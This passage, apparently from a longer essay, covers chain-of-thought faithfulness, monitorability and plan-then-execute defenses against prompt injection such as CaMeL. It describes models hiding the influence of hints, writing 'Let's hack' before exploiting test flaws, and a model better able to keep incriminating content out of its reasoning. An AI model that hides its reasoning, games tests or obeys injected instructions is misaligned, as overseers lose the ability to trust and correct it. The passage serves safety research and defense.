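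Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 40 to 90 percent across models. Three ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgment gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87 percent of the reasoning but only 29 percent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answers will miss many acknowledgments.

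*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

These experiments test whether the reasoning explains an answer, not whether it helps a reader predict one. Suppose a hint leads a model to argue for C, and the argument doesn't mention the hint. Someone who reads the argument will correctly predict that the model will answer C. But if asked what the model would do with a hint toward D, the same reader would probably still say C. A supervisor who reads incomplete reasoning can therefore predict the next action without being able to tell when the behavior will change, which is often what the supervisor most needs to know.

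### Reasoning as working memory

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model cannot do some tasks without writing down its reasoning. Most current language models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only as text the model has written. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

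If a harmful action needs more reasoning than a model can do without writing it out, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text, where a second program may detect it. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote remarks such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In easier tasks, models may still reason in writing out of habit, but an observer can't count on it. Even in hard tasks, the text may contain only part of the reasoning that matters, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

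The position paper also warns that this opportunity could be lost. Training that rewards only correct results may lead models away from readable language, and training that rewards reasoning that looks good may make it less faithful. New architectures might let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical report as describing "a substantial decrease".

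OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a definition of monitorability that concerns how much a model's reasoning reveals about its misbehavior, so a model can behave better and still be harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking a model besides reading its chain of thought.

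Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation between written tokens. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They did not claim that the technique necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

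### Fixing the calls in advance

Some engineers now use ordinary software to enforce an agent's plan instead of relying on the model to follow it. Their main reason is prompt injection, in which a web page or an email contains instructions that a language model may carry out as if they came from its user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense called plan-then-execute, in which the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside text.

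Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the schedule to the boss's address. No calendar entry can then add a third call or change the recipient.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a computer program instead of a list as its plan. One language model writes the program without access to outside text. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads that text when the program requires it and returns a value, such as a date or a summary. An interpreter runs the program and passes the values from step to step.

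| Fixed before the program runs | Open until it runs |
|---|---|
| Which tools it can call | What the calendar contains |
| The order of the calls, and the conditions for each branch | Which branch it takes |
| The recipient, if the user named one | What the email says |

This design deliberately adopts the plan-as-program view. Agre and Chapman thought a mechanical executive was too dumb to use a plan well, but here its inability to reinterpret the plan is the safeguard. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) also recommends the design for its "predictability". A reader can predict what the agent will not do by checking every branch of the plan for calls that should not be there, but a malicious calendar entry could still change the wording of the email.

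The design excludes some useful tasks. An assistant working through a to-do list in a colleague's email cannot choose all its actions before reading the email. The planner also has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents needed full descriptions of the output formats to perform reasonably well, but considered writing them a modest job that engineers do only once for each set of tools.

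When tasks are well defined, agents can plan everything in advance with very little loss of accuracy. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), agents that planned a whole data task at the start, and replanned only when necessary, were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time and used fewer tokens.

Oota and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which software made the agent follow its original plan without replanning. Enforcing the plan worked better than giving the agent a plan as text in nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 15 to 52 percent. A version that could revise the rest of its plan after each step did better than the fixed plan in seven combinations and worse in five. The seven included all three models on ALFWorld, where the improvement was as much as 11 percentage points.

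These results count to some extent against the critics of the 1980s. Agre and Chapman expected an agent to do better with a plan it could interpret than with one it had to execute, but these models usually did better when they had to execute the plan. A weak model seems to lose more by drifting from its plan than by sticking to a mediocre one. But little changes in these benchmarks unless the agent changes it, so the tasks leave out most of the unexpected obstacles and opportunities, such as closed doors and nearby pens, that made fixed plans fail.

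### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

The disadvantage is much greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents and tests it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. The planner never sees the screen and writes one complete program before the agent acts. As it runs, the program repeatedly has another model describe the screen, compares the description with the cases the planner wrote into the program, and takes the matching branch.

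With this design, the strongest models reached at most 57 percent of the performance they achieve when they can look at the screen before choosing each action. Some smaller open-source models improved by up to 19 percent.

The programs also grew, from an average of 52 lines for tasks with calendars, email and similar tools to 213 lines for computer use. The number of branches rose from about 4 to 40, and roughly half the steps in a program were fallbacks that a given run never used. This fits Agre and Chapman's complaint that a planner has to spell out a great deal for a dumb executive. The number of branches stayed manageable because many surprises are common to most tasks, and the planner's instructions included standard routines for cookie banners, failed clicks and browsers that were already open.

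The 57 percent figure reflects losses both from planning without seeing the screen and from being unable to change the plan afterward. STRIPS started from a description of the room, but this planner has to guess what is on the screen when the task begins.

A reader also learns less from a fixed sequence of clicks than from a fixed sequence of email calls. A call that sends a message to a named person has a clear meaning, but the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. This is Agre and Chapman's problem of finding block A. Tools with names and fixed formats work like their bar codes, but a screen has no equivalent that the planner can rely on.

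Designers have since begun to make the plan less rigid. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) argues that treating the whole screen as untrusted "destroys utility", so its planner can see the parts that outsiders could not have written. In *Secure-CUA* (2026), the planner commits to only one decision at a time, with a few branches and a fallback, then looks at the trusted parts of the screen again.

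Both designs still keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, but they no longer fix the whole sequence in advance. An agent can therefore decide what to do as it goes along, as the critics recommended, and still be protected against injected instructions, provided its designers control which information can affect its decisions.
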